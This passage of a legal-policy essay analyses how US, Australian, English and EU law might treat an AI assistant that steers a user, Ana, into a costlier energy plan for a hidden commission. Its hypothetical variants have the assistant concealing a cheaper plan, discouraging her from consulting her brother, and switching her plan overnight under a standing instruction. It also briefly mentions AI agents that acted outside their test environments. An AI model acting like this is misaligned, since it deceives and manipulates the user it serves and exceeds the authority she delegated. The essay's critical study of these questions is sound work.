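The second part of the test is harder. Gillis and colleagues explain that an injury is not unfair if it results from consumers' own free and informed choice. In the Orkin case, the appeals court considered whether customers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it. Ana had the means, since she could have found the $300 plan on a comparison website in a few minutes. But she had no reason to look, because she thought the assistant had already compared plans. The FTC's 1980 statement supports her, since one of its examples of unfairness is a seller who withholds critical price information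 and so leaves buyers unable to compare.

In an examination manual that a federal court vacated in 2023 over its treatment of discrimination, the CFPB wrote that consumers need not take impractical steps to protect themselves, such as hiring an independent expert. A user who had to check every recommendation against a second source would gain little from asking an adviser. The deployer is in a stronger position if it clearly discloses that some suppliers pay it, because a prominent notice gives the user a reason to look elsewhere, while a sentence buried in the terms of service does not.

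The last part, which weighs the injury against the benefits, depends heavily on which benefits count. If the FTC counted the whole value of a free assistant, it could hardly ever object to a commission. Gillis and colleagues prefer to count only benefits that are strictly necessary to the specific practice, in this case hiding the cheaper plan. The $60 may help fund the free service, but Ana loses $120 so that the deployer can receive it. She would be better off taking the $300 plan and paying the deployer $60 for its advice.

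This balancing has no agreed weights. In simulations with lending data, Gillis and colleagues found that the same model could pass or fail the unfairness test depending on how much accuracy the lender had to give up for each point of reduction in disparities between groups. Regulators have not said what that rate should be. With the energy plans, both sides of the balance can at least be measured in dollars.

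### Abusiveness, the closest test

The abusiveness test is the closest to undue influence because it covers firms that take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on them to act in the consumer's interests. Such reliance resembles the relationship of trust in private law, but the agency does not have to prove that the firm dominated anyone, and conduct can be abusive even if every statement was true. Gillis and colleagues give the examples of a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms and a tax-preparation bot that invents deductions. In both, the company may mislead its customers and exploit their reliance.

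In February 2024, the CFPB applied the test to a situation much like Ana's, warning operators of comparison-shopping tools for financial products that they could break the law by steering users toward products because of what the operators earned from them. It withdrew this warning in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute is unchanged, so a court could still reach the same conclusion, but the agency has signaled that it is unlikely to bring such a case.

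The test would probably cover Ana's assistant if it hid a cheaper credit card from her in return for a commission. It does not cover advice about an energy plan, although she relies on the assistant in the same way. Congress wrote the test for financial firms after the 2008 crisis and did not have general-purpose advisers in mind.

Some states go further. New York's governor signed a law in December 2025 that bans unfair and abusive practices by businesses generally, though only the state's attorney general can enforce those bans. Every state has a statute similar to the FTC Act, according to Gillis and colleagues, but few mention abusive practices. The state statutes let consumers sue, and many provide for attorney's fees or minimum damages, which makes a $120 claim more practical to bring unless an arbitration clause keeps it out of court. Fourteen states exempt utilities, so in those states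 Ana might be able to sue the deployer but not the energy supplier.

The state statutes matter more now because, three weeks into the second Trump administration, the CFPB ordered its staff to stop investigative work. State attorneys general can also enforce the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that contains the abusiveness test, without waiting for the CFPB.

### Pressure and standing instructions

Variant B, which fits private-law undue influence best, is a weak case under the FTC Act. If the assistant falsely implied that the $420 plan was about to disappear, that was deceptive. But its remark that Ana's brother did not understand her is closer to an opinion than a factual claim. On unfairness, the deployer would argue that Ana could have avoided the loss by making a phone call.

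The FTC's 1980 statement mentions "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", but its example is the sale of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Ana is a healthy adult buying electricity. The FTC would have a better argument if the deployer had tested the remark about relatives on thousands of users and kept it because it raised sign-ups. It could then argue that people cannot reasonably avoid a tactic they do not recognize as one.

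Variant C fits American law better than European law, because a practice can be unfair under American law even if the consumer made no decision. Ana lost $120 while she was asleep, and she could not have avoided a switch she did not know about. In 2016, a federal court held Amazon liable for unfairly billing parents for in-app purchases their children made without parental consent. Ana, however, had authorized some purchases, so the FTC would have to argue that her instruction did not cover this one.

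The deployer could defend itself if it had sent Ana a notice the next morning with an easy, free way to reverse the switch, because she could then have avoided most of the loss. But the notice would have to tell her about the $300 plan, or she would have no reason to reverse the switch.

### The argument that old principles absorb new technology

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, believes agencies should enforce the existing tests before Congress writes new ones. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that an AI agent could take the blame for what a company set it to do. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their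 Actions* (2026) reports that businesses cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong.

FTC Chair Ferguson thinks new law is premature. In his view, Congress could consider new powers if product-liability and consumer-protection law prove insufficient, but it should not listen only to the companies that already dominate the market. He also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

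The comparison with a tool is a convincing argument that a deployer should be responsible for its assistant's sales talk, just as a company cannot blame the printer for a misleading brochure. But the comparison does not show whether the sales talk was unlawful. In Variant B, the deployer could accept full responsibility for every word and still argue that none of it was deceptive or unfair.

The fullest academic defense of this position is *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that general rules on fraud, negligence and consumer protection adapt to new technology better than statutes written for it. One example is the elevator, which legislators feared and regulated in detail. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators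 before 7 a.m.

General rules often apply to what someone did, regardless of the tool they used. In defamation law, for example, a defendant can be liable for damaging words that nobody wrote on purpose. A Georgia court allowed a libel claim in 1983 after a telephone directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson reasons that a company can likewise be liable for a language model's false statement if it designed the model badly or left the statement up after learning of the error.

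Dickinson applies this reasoning to dark patterns too. Shoppers can get around the mild ones, such as a preselected box for marketing emails, or punish the company by going elsewhere. Fraud law, the FTC Act and state statutes already prohibit the serious ones, such as fake countdown timers and invented shortages. Dickinson therefore considers new legislation on dark patterns a mistake, arguing that established technology companies would help write it and that it might be out of date within a few years.

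The case for relying on existing law is weakest when persuasion is truthful but hard to escape. Shoppers can abandon an annoying website, but a user who has confided in an assistant for months may not want to leave, and may not notice what it is doing. In an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, Dickinson (2025) criticizes the EU's Digital Services Act for banning manipulative interfaces, because the ban could cover offers that are "truthful but especially persuasive". On this view, existing law misses some of the conduct that troubles its critics, but most of that conduct should stay legal.

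Readers who accept that premise will find existing law nearly sufficient, but those who think Variant B is wrong even if every statement in it was true will not, however well the FTC enforces its tests. They disagree about which kinds of persuasion the law should forbid, and showing that old doctrines can adapt cannot resolve that disagreement.

Dickinson also relies on the traditional division of labor in consumer law, in which sellers must be honest and buyers must look after their own interests. AI agents complicate that division because sensible buyers look after their interests partly by asking advisers. If the seller funds the adviser, the buyer has done her part and still gets a bad deal.

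*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts think American law may not cover agents that go rogue. This doubt matters less in Ana's case, because her assistant's action directly benefited its deployer. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan has called self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI.

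### Rytr and Amazon Prime

An approach that relies on enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In 2024, when Khan was chair, the FTC settled with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC should not penalize the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could misuse it. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the agency had withdrawn the order, concluding that the case had not met the requirements of section 5 and had unduly burdened AI innovation.

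The withdrawal is consistent with Ferguson's later remarks, because Rytr sold a tool that customers might use to deceive someone else, whereas Ana's deployer deals with her directly. The reasoning behind the withdrawal would mainly protect a company that supplied the underlying model and knew nothing about the commissions. But the FTC is an uncertain source of protection, since it withdrew the order without any change in the statute. An agency that waits for demonstrated injury will also tend to act late against steering, because people who overpay usually do not know it.

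The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It reportedly concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that acted outside their test environments, none of which involves sales advice.

The FTC's case over Amazon's Prime subscription program is better evidence of what enforcement can achieve. The agency sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had designed its checkout pages so that shoppers enrolled without meaning to, and had made cancellation needlessly difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancellation easy.

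The FTC thus won a large sum and changes to the design without any statute that mentions dark patterns. But its complaint combined the general tests with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms before they take billing details, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. A week before the settlement, the judge had ruled that Amazon broke that law by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms.

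The 2010 law also made the penalty possible. A company's first violation of section 5 normally carries no civil penalty, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds in federal court. The Amazon case therefore supports enforcing existing law, but it also supports having specific rules, which weakens Dickinson's claim that general principles work better. Ana's one-year energy contract might not fall under the 2010 law. Steering within a conversation is also harder to prove than a confusing checkout page, which anyone can photograph.

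### Unconscionable conduct in Australia

Australia has a broader standard. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits unconscionable conduct in connection with the supply of goods or services. Under the section, the older equitable doctrine does not limit this ban, and a system of conduct can breach the ban even if nobody identifies a particular victim. Section 22 lists circumstances that a court may consider, including the parties' bargaining strength, any "undue influence or pressure" or unfair tactics, what an equivalent product would have cost elsewhere, and whether each side acted in good faith.

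Courts still set a high threshold. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), a case on a parallel provision for financial services, the High Court ruled four to three for a storekeeper who sold goods on credit to Indigenous customers while holding their bank cards and PINs. The majority gave weight to evidence that the customers understood the arrangement and found it useful. A deployer whose users like their assistant would make a similar argument.

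*Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) is more helpful to users of AI agents. A college removed two checks that protected people from unsuitable or unwanted enrollments, knowing that some would then end up in debt for courses they would never take. The High Court held that this was unconscionable. A deployer that removed its agent's confirmation step, knowing that the agent often bought overpriced plans, would be in a comparable position.

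None of this is needed for Variant A, because section 18 bans misleading or deceptive conduct. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, has already won a case against the hotel comparison site Trivago. The facts were very similar to Ana's, except that they involved hotel rooms and a search page instead of energy plans and a chat window. Trivago gave the most prominent place to offers that it presented as the best deals, but commissions from booking sites influenced which offers it chose. In about two-thirds of listings, a cheaper offer was available. The Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in 2022.

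### Australia's new ban on unfair trading

Australia's new general prohibition on unfair trading practices takes effect in July 2027, along with rules on subscription contracts and drip pricing, in which a seller reveals compulsory charges late in a purchase. An ACCC official quoted in AAP's *Consumer watchdog bares teeth at dodgy digital sellers* expects the changes to "enhance our ability to address harmful conduct".

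In 2024 the Treasury consulted on banning conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's economic decisions and causes material detriment. A test like that would suit Variant B, because a regulator would not have to show that the assistant gave false information or that its conduct was unconscionable. A court would still have to decide when persuasion becomes unreasonable and whether $120 is material.

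A Treasury review in October 2025 found existing consumer law suitable for AI. The consumer organization CHOICE disagrees, arguing that people remain exposed to harm from AI because legislators have not broadened the Australian Consumer Law. It also wants the ACCC to have enough funding to check compliance. The two views are fairly close, because Australia has not written special rules for AI agents but did decide that its general law had a gap, which it is filling with another general rule. This supports Dickinson's preference for general law over technology-specific rules, but not the claim that existing law is enough.

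Existing law governs AI shopping agents until July 2027. The ACCC tells consumers that all their usual rights apply when they shop online, but that it does not resolve individual complaints against online businesses. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) says retailers are bound by what their chatbots promise and recommends that they hand customers over to a person before any substantial financial commitment.

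Ana's case under Australian law is strongest in Variant A, where *Trivago* is a close precedent. In Variant B, she could rely on the statutory reference to undue influence or pressure. But a court would probably not find the conduct unconscionable on the basis of a single $120 loss, so the ACCC would do better to challenge the assistant's sales method as a system.

The same approach offers the best argument in Variant C. If the deployer knew that overnight switches were leaving customers worse off and still did not ask them to confirm, a regulator could compare it with the college in *Productivity Partners*. If the deployer did not know, its conduct might only be careless, and the regulator would have to look instead at what Ana was told when she gave the instruction.

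## The case for a legal duty of loyalty

Consumer law and the private-law doctrines mostly treat Ana as a buyer who must look after her own interests, and they limit how a company may influence her. Under a duty of loyalty, by contrast, a fiduciary must act in someone else's interest and may not profit from the position without that person's informed consent. Lawyers and trustees owe this duty, as do legal agents, such as a broker who buys shares for a client.

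If Ana's deployer owed her a duty of loyalty, taking the $60 without telling her would be a breach. She would not have to prove that the assistant pressured her, that she was vulnerable, or that the commission changed the recommendation. She might not need to prove a loss either. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), an adviser had helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo while secretly taking €10 million from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the whole commission belonged to the investors.

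The rule is strict because a client can rarely find out what the adviser would have recommended without the payment. Users of AI agents have the same problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with the seller. The user got the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty.

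### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. An AI agent also has no money to pay a judgment. Any duty of loyalty therefore has to fall on a company.

If a court treated the deployer as Ana's legal agent, the deployer would have to follow her instructions, take reasonable care, tell her what she needed to know about the task and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, draw a comparison with real estate, where one agent cannot loyally serve both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. A deployer has much the same conflict if it advises Ana while a supplier pays it for sign-ups.

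Agency would also have a disadvantage for Ana, because legal agents can bind the people they act for. If she had given the deployer authority to switch her plan, she could be bound to the supplier even if the deployer chose badly, and would have to claim her loss from the deployer.

Genasci Smith and her coauthors doubt that courts will find an agency relationship, because the user would need direct control over the AI agent's actions. That requirement seems too demanding. People who hire a stockbroker don't supervise the broker's research, but they can give and withdraw instructions, as Ana can. The deployer has a better argument, which is that a legal agent must agree to act for the other person. It will say that it agreed only to supply software, and its terms of service will probably support that.

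### Information fiduciaries and the problem of two masters

Fiduciary duties do not depend on agency, since a trustee is a fiduciary but takes no orders from the beneficiary. For 25 years, scholars have used this wider category to argue for imposing duties on technology companies. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* credits the idea to Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users have every element of a fiduciary relationship.

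Law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain developed the best-known version of a duty of loyalty, which calls digital platforms "information fiduciaries". As Goodman (2026) summarizes it in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, platforms would work under constraints similar to those on doctors and lawyers. They could not use personal data to abuse their users' trust, and could share the data only with companies that accepted similar rules.

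In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen objected that such a company would have to be loyal to two groups with opposed interests. Its directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, shareholders benefit from whatever keeps people scrolling, so a duty to put users first would conflict with the business. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant platforms look trustworthy and weaken the case for structural reform, such as limits on their business models.

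The first objection has a fairly good legal answer. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they can do for shareholders, just as safety law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients or clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

This shows that the duties can coexist in principle. Whether a company would comply depends on how much of its income comes from the conflict. A company that funds its assistant through subscriptions could give up commissions fairly easily, but one that relies on commissions would need another source of income. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, expects fiduciary-style duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. In Ana's case, a fee of $5 a month would replace the whole commission and still leave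 her better off on the $300 plan.

Khan and Pozen's second objection is harder to answer. A duty of loyalty would not stop one company from owning the assistant, the marketplace and the advertising business, and the company could cite the duty to reassure people.

### When trust makes a deployer a fiduciary

Marks accepts that fiduciary law was a poor fit for platforms, because someone scrolling through a feed has not given the platform a task it could perform loyally or disloyally. Ana did give her assistant a task, and her trust left her exposed if it used its discretion badly.

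In Marks's account, whether the duty arises depends on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. Systems therefore fall on a spectrum, from those that companies deliberately market in traditional fiduciary roles, such as adviser or therapist, to those that users credit with an authority the system never claimed. A store's shopping assistant, such as Walmart's Sparky, probably belongs near the second end, since most shoppers can guess that it serves the store.

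The most original part of the argument is that an AI system, unlike a calculator, can create an expectation of loyalty through its own speech. If Ana's assistant told her "I only want what's best for you", that could help create the deployer's duty even if no advertisement had made a similar promise. Marks would hold the deployer responsible even if it had never approved those words, because it put the system in front of a vulnerable user.

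Three duties would follow:

- Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance.
- Care would require competence in line with what the system was built to do and can actually do.
- Confidentiality would prevent the deployer from disclosing or making money from what users confide, unless they authorized it.

These duties would cover only what the system undertook to do. A company that deploys a medical chatbot would not become the user's doctor, and a company that owes loyalty when its assistant picks an energy plan would not owe it in its other dealings with that user. This limit also weakens Khan and Pozen's objection, because directors would not have to put users first across the whole business.

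Marks would not let companies avoid the duty of loyalty through boilerplate, the standard terms that users accept without reading. A company that invites deep trust and then disclaims responsibility in the fine print is engaging in the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes loyalty as a principle for designing conversational agents, so that designers and courts would apply the same standard.

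### Can courts do this without a statute?

Marks thinks courts can begin recognizing a duty of loyalty now, because common-law judges have long identified fiduciary relationships in new settings by looking closely at the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the duty will require legislation or regulation. The two positions partly address different questions, since Genasci Smith and colleagues have doubts about agency law, while Marks relies on fiduciary law in general. But a recent English case suggests that Marks is too optimistic even about fiduciary law.

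In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders without properly disclosing them. The Court of Appeal held that the dealers owed their customers duties that made the commissions unlawful. The UK Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling, reasoning that a fiduciary must have undertaken to put the other person's interests first, and a dealer is plainly trying to sell a car. The customers' trust in the dealer did not change this. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under a consumer-credit statute, partly because the commission made up 55 percent of the total charge for his loan.

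Unlike a car dealer, a general AI assistant has nothing of its own to sell Ana and provides only advice, which helps her case. If its deployer markets it as a personal adviser, a judge could find the undertaking that was missing in *Hopcraft*. If users are told little about the assistant's role, the ruling makes the claim difficult, at least in England, because a user's reliance alone will not be enough.

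Courts also need cases to decide, and Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits over small, hidden losses would hold the industry to account. Marks is probably right that a court could recognize the duty in a strong case, such as an AI financial adviser that took kickbacks. But it might be many years before there were enough such rulings for ordinary deployers to know what they may do.

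The Stanford brief therefore recommends that Congress pass a narrow statute. It would cover both the developer of the model and the deployer, but only for what an agent does within the authority the user delegated to it. It would follow the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes companies that deal with pension plans fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. The companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests, limit their use of the user's data to the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and ask the user before certain high-stakes actions. The statute would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it would not initially cover Ana's energy plan.

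### Helpers for consumers, and how platforms block them

A duty of loyalty does little for people who cannot get a loyal agent. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* traces this problem to the Great Depression, when Congress passed major laws to protect workers, investors and consumers. Workers got a legal right of access to unions, and investors got advisers with heightened duties. For consumers, Congress gave the FTC the power in 1938 to stop unfair and deceptive practices. That power concerns the relationship between buyer and seller, and the law did nothing to provide the buyer with an agent.

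The omission made sense at the time, because consumers rarely had third-party help, even when they bought a home. Hiring a person to save a few dollars on groceries would never have been worthwhile. An AI agent can cheaply visit every website and compare final prices, including fees.

Companies that benefit from confused shoppers have reason to use lawsuits and technical barriers to keep such agents out. Van Loo gives the example of Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. After it became popular, Twitter withdrew the app's free access, and the business could not continue. Amazon has similarly tried to block shopping agents from Perplexity and ChatGPT, though it has at least a plausible security argument.

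Van Loo proposes first ensuring that helpful agents exist, if necessary by requiring large companies to give them access, and then ensuring that they are loyal, in some cases through a fiduciary duty. Traditional consumer law holds advisers to the same standard as sellers, although people may trust an adviser too much and be unable to judge its work. Some existing laws already take steps toward what Van Loo proposes. California lets consumers obtain their data in a form they can pass to another company, and federal law requires credit card companies to investigate disputed charges. Van Loo also considers criticisms, including the limited evidence of success.

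The two steps depend on each other. A duty of loyalty alone would leave users with honest agents that cannot enter the largest shops. Granting agents access without that duty would let in agents that steer users toward whichever company pays the most.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a federal bill that combines provisions on access and loyalty, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (S. 5051). He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July.

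The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give users of a large online platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and manage settings there on the same terms as the user. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and could charge only for heavy use.

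A custodial user agent is software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on her behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It would owe its user several duties:

- It must not manage her affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations.
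- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must protect her data and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request.
- It must not pass its authority to another agent unless she specifically allows this and the other agent owes her the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure its agents comply, and would be responsible for a pattern of violations.

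Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting that they comply, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration or delegate the evaluation to an approved certification body. Certification would create a presumption that the agent complies, which the FTC could rebut. The FTC could remove providers that break the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Users could complain to the FTC but would get no new right to sue.

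#### What the bill allows and which agents it misses

*AI AGENT Act*, a short summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes these obligations as a duty of loyalty. They are weaker than the traditional duty because they include no general ban on undisclosed commissions. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* accepts that providers might earn money from affiliate links, which pay them for sales, as long as the agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's. A regulator would therefore have to prove that the agent served its user badly, which the traditional rule does not require.

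The draft's wording is also a problem, because it prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but the commission goes to the provider. A court would probably read the provision to include the provider, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

The bill would not cover many agents. It would exclude agents that only advise, because they do not deal with a platform on anyone's behalf. It would also exclude agents that buy from companies too small to count as a *large* platform, and no American energy supplier has close to 50 million customers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not address agents that take over a user's browser and visit a website as if they were the user. Agents that act secretly might also be excluded, since the definition covers only agents that users have authorized to act transparently.

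A popular AI assistant could itself qualify as a large platform, because the definition includes AI services. It would then have to give rival agents access, but it would owe its own users a duty of loyalty only when it acted as their custodial agent on a large platform.

#### Goodman's criticisms

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, welcomed the June draft's aims but thinks the technology for enforcing it does not exist yet. The draft requires records of what agents do, but regulators would also need to know why the agents did it. Goodman writes that reliable explanations are not available, and that when several agents interact, nobody may be able to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. She does not consider this fatal to the draft, because Congress could push companies and researchers to develop better auditing.

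An agent must also work out what its user wants. Shoppers care about price, quality, status, ethics and taste, and these often conflict. When an agent picks an expensive product, a mistake about the user's preferences may look exactly like favoritism toward the seller.

Owens and Law reply to arguments from complexity that companies that cannot make sure their agents act in good faith have made a case against deploying them. That goes too far for agents that occasionally misjudge someone's taste. A better answer is that a rule about payments requires much less insight into the software, because a deployer's accounts show who paid it and for which sales, even if nobody can explain why the model ranked one plan above another. Goodman's objection is therefore stronger against the bill, which depends on how well the agent served its user, than against a strict ban on undisclosed commissions.

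Goodman also worries that the FTC, which decides which agents may register, is now open to political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies. The EU's experience with Meta and Apple also suggests that it is difficult to make large platforms open their systems, even with a law in force.

#### Where the bill stands

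The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record of the introduction of S. 5051, lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. No hearing or vote had been reported by early December. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, blocked a different AI bill of Warner's in late September. Unless S. 5051 passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

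### Would consent empty the duty?

Fiduciaries can act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. That exception could defeat the purpose of imposing a duty of loyalty on software companies, which obtain consent from millions of users. If a sentence in the terms of service such as "we may receive commissions from some partners" were enough, every deployer would add it without changing anything else.

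Warner's bill avoids this by making its duties impossible to waive. However, some people would happily use a free assistant that earns commissions, just as they use free comparison websites. If a strict ban on commissions were also impossible to waive, they would be left with a subscription they may not want or be able to afford.

Traditional fiduciary law offers a middle option. A client's consent counts only if the fiduciary has disclosed every fact that would matter to the decision, and it generally has to relate to a specific transaction or type of transaction. For Ana, adequate disclosure would be something like "this plan costs $420 and its supplier pays us $60; a plan for $300 would suit you equally well and pays us nothing". Hardly anyone would agree to the more expensive plan after reading that. The requirement would therefore stop the harmful recommendation and still let the deployer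 earn commission on plans that are worth buying.

This goes further than a bare duty to disclose payments, such as the one in the EU's proposed DFA, because the deployer must also reveal the better alternative. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. Experiments can test how people react to such notices, but even a perfectly clear notice has a weakness when it comes from the assistant itself. An assistant that Ana has trusted for months could present the conflict as a small formality, and she would be depending on its advice to decide whether to trust it. A court that took fiduciary law seriously would be suspicious of consent obtained that way.

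### Ana's claims against a loyal adviser

If Ana could show that the deployer owed her this duty, Variant A would be simple. The deployer took $60 without her informed consent, so it would have to hand over that money, and it might also owe her the $120. She could also have a stronger case against the supplier, because English courts can let a client undo a contract with someone who secretly paid her agent or other fiduciary. She would have to show that the supplier knew about the commission and knew the deployer was acting for her, and probably also that it knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that nobody had told her about the commission.

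In Variant B, a loyal adviser would have encouraged Ana to call her brother, or at least not discouraged her. Marks's version of the duty expressly covers the exploitation of emotional reliance, so Ana would not need to prove that the assistant overcame her will or that the plan was suspiciously bad. She could use the months of conversation as evidence that the relationship existed. But if the deployer had gained nothing from the sale, the same remark would be poor advice, and her complaint would be about care rather than loyalty.

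The duty adds most in Variant C. Undue influence hardly applies there, but a duty of loyalty covers how the deployer used the power Ana gave it, even while she was asleep. The deployer used her standing instruction to earn $60 at her expense. It could argue that she consented when she set up the instruction, but her general permission to switch plans does not cover choosing a worse plan for a commission.

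The AI AGENT Act would not help Ana in any variant, because her energy supplier is too small to count as a large platform. If the assistant had overpaid for a television on a marketplace with 60 million customers, the bill would probably cover the purchase, and the FTC could treat it as a violation even if Ana never noticed.

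## The case for new rules written for manipulation and AI agents

Courts may take years to recognize a duty of loyalty, so people who favor new rules want legislators to state in advance what manipulative software and shopping agents may not do. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that EU law does too little about unfair commercial practices online. The EU already bans some manipulation by AI, and its institutions are about to negotiate another law that would regulate shopping agents.

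### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior, or is meant to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

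Subliminal techniques work below awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice, and an assistant that chats in plain words does not work that way. Deception is easier to establish, because the assistant in Variant A falsely calls the $420 plan the best one for Ana.

Variant B, where the assistant discourages her from calling her brother, looks more like manipulation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people judge for themselves. The guidelines do not bind courts. They also acknowledge that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, so a deployer would gain little by showing that no employee wrote the remark about the brother.

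The ban on exploiting vulnerability is narrower than it sounds. A "specific social or economic situation" includes extreme poverty, and in the Commission's view it can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. It does not include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still count as manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), however. An agent that keeps offering loans to a user who has just lost her job could break the ban. In the example, Ana appears to have a job and no debts, so she could not rely on the ban.

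To count as distortion under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is close to the UCPD test, and Ana would rely on much the same evidence. Nobody would have to prove that the deployer meant to distort her choice, because the effect is enough.

### Could $120 a year be significant harm?

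Financial loss can count as harm under Article 5 of the AI Act. The Act's preamble mentions "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on financial interests, and under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A loss of $120 a year is 1.25 percent of income even for someone living on $800 a month, and few authorities would call that significant.

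An authority could try adding the losses together. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a "group of persons", and 100,000 users steered in the same way would together overpay by $12 million a year. The wording leaves room for this argument, but the guidelines weigh against it because no member of the group would lose much. American unfairness law allows small losses to be added together, as in the Orkin case.

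Adding up one person's losses would be more promising. According to the preamble, harm can accumulate over time. A general assistant may choose a user's phone contract, insurance, groceries and travel as well as her energy plan. If it costs her $120 a year on each of ten contracts, she loses $1,200 a year, and the harm looks serious after a few years. An authority would have to examine everything the assistant did for her and treat it as one practice.

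The ban would apply more easily to a single large loss, such as the $15,000 home battery for a rented apartment. It mostly does not cover ordinary steering. That limit is defensible in a law that bans whole uses of a technology, but it means the AI Act gives Ana almost no extra protection.

### What the Digital Fairness Act keeps and what it changes

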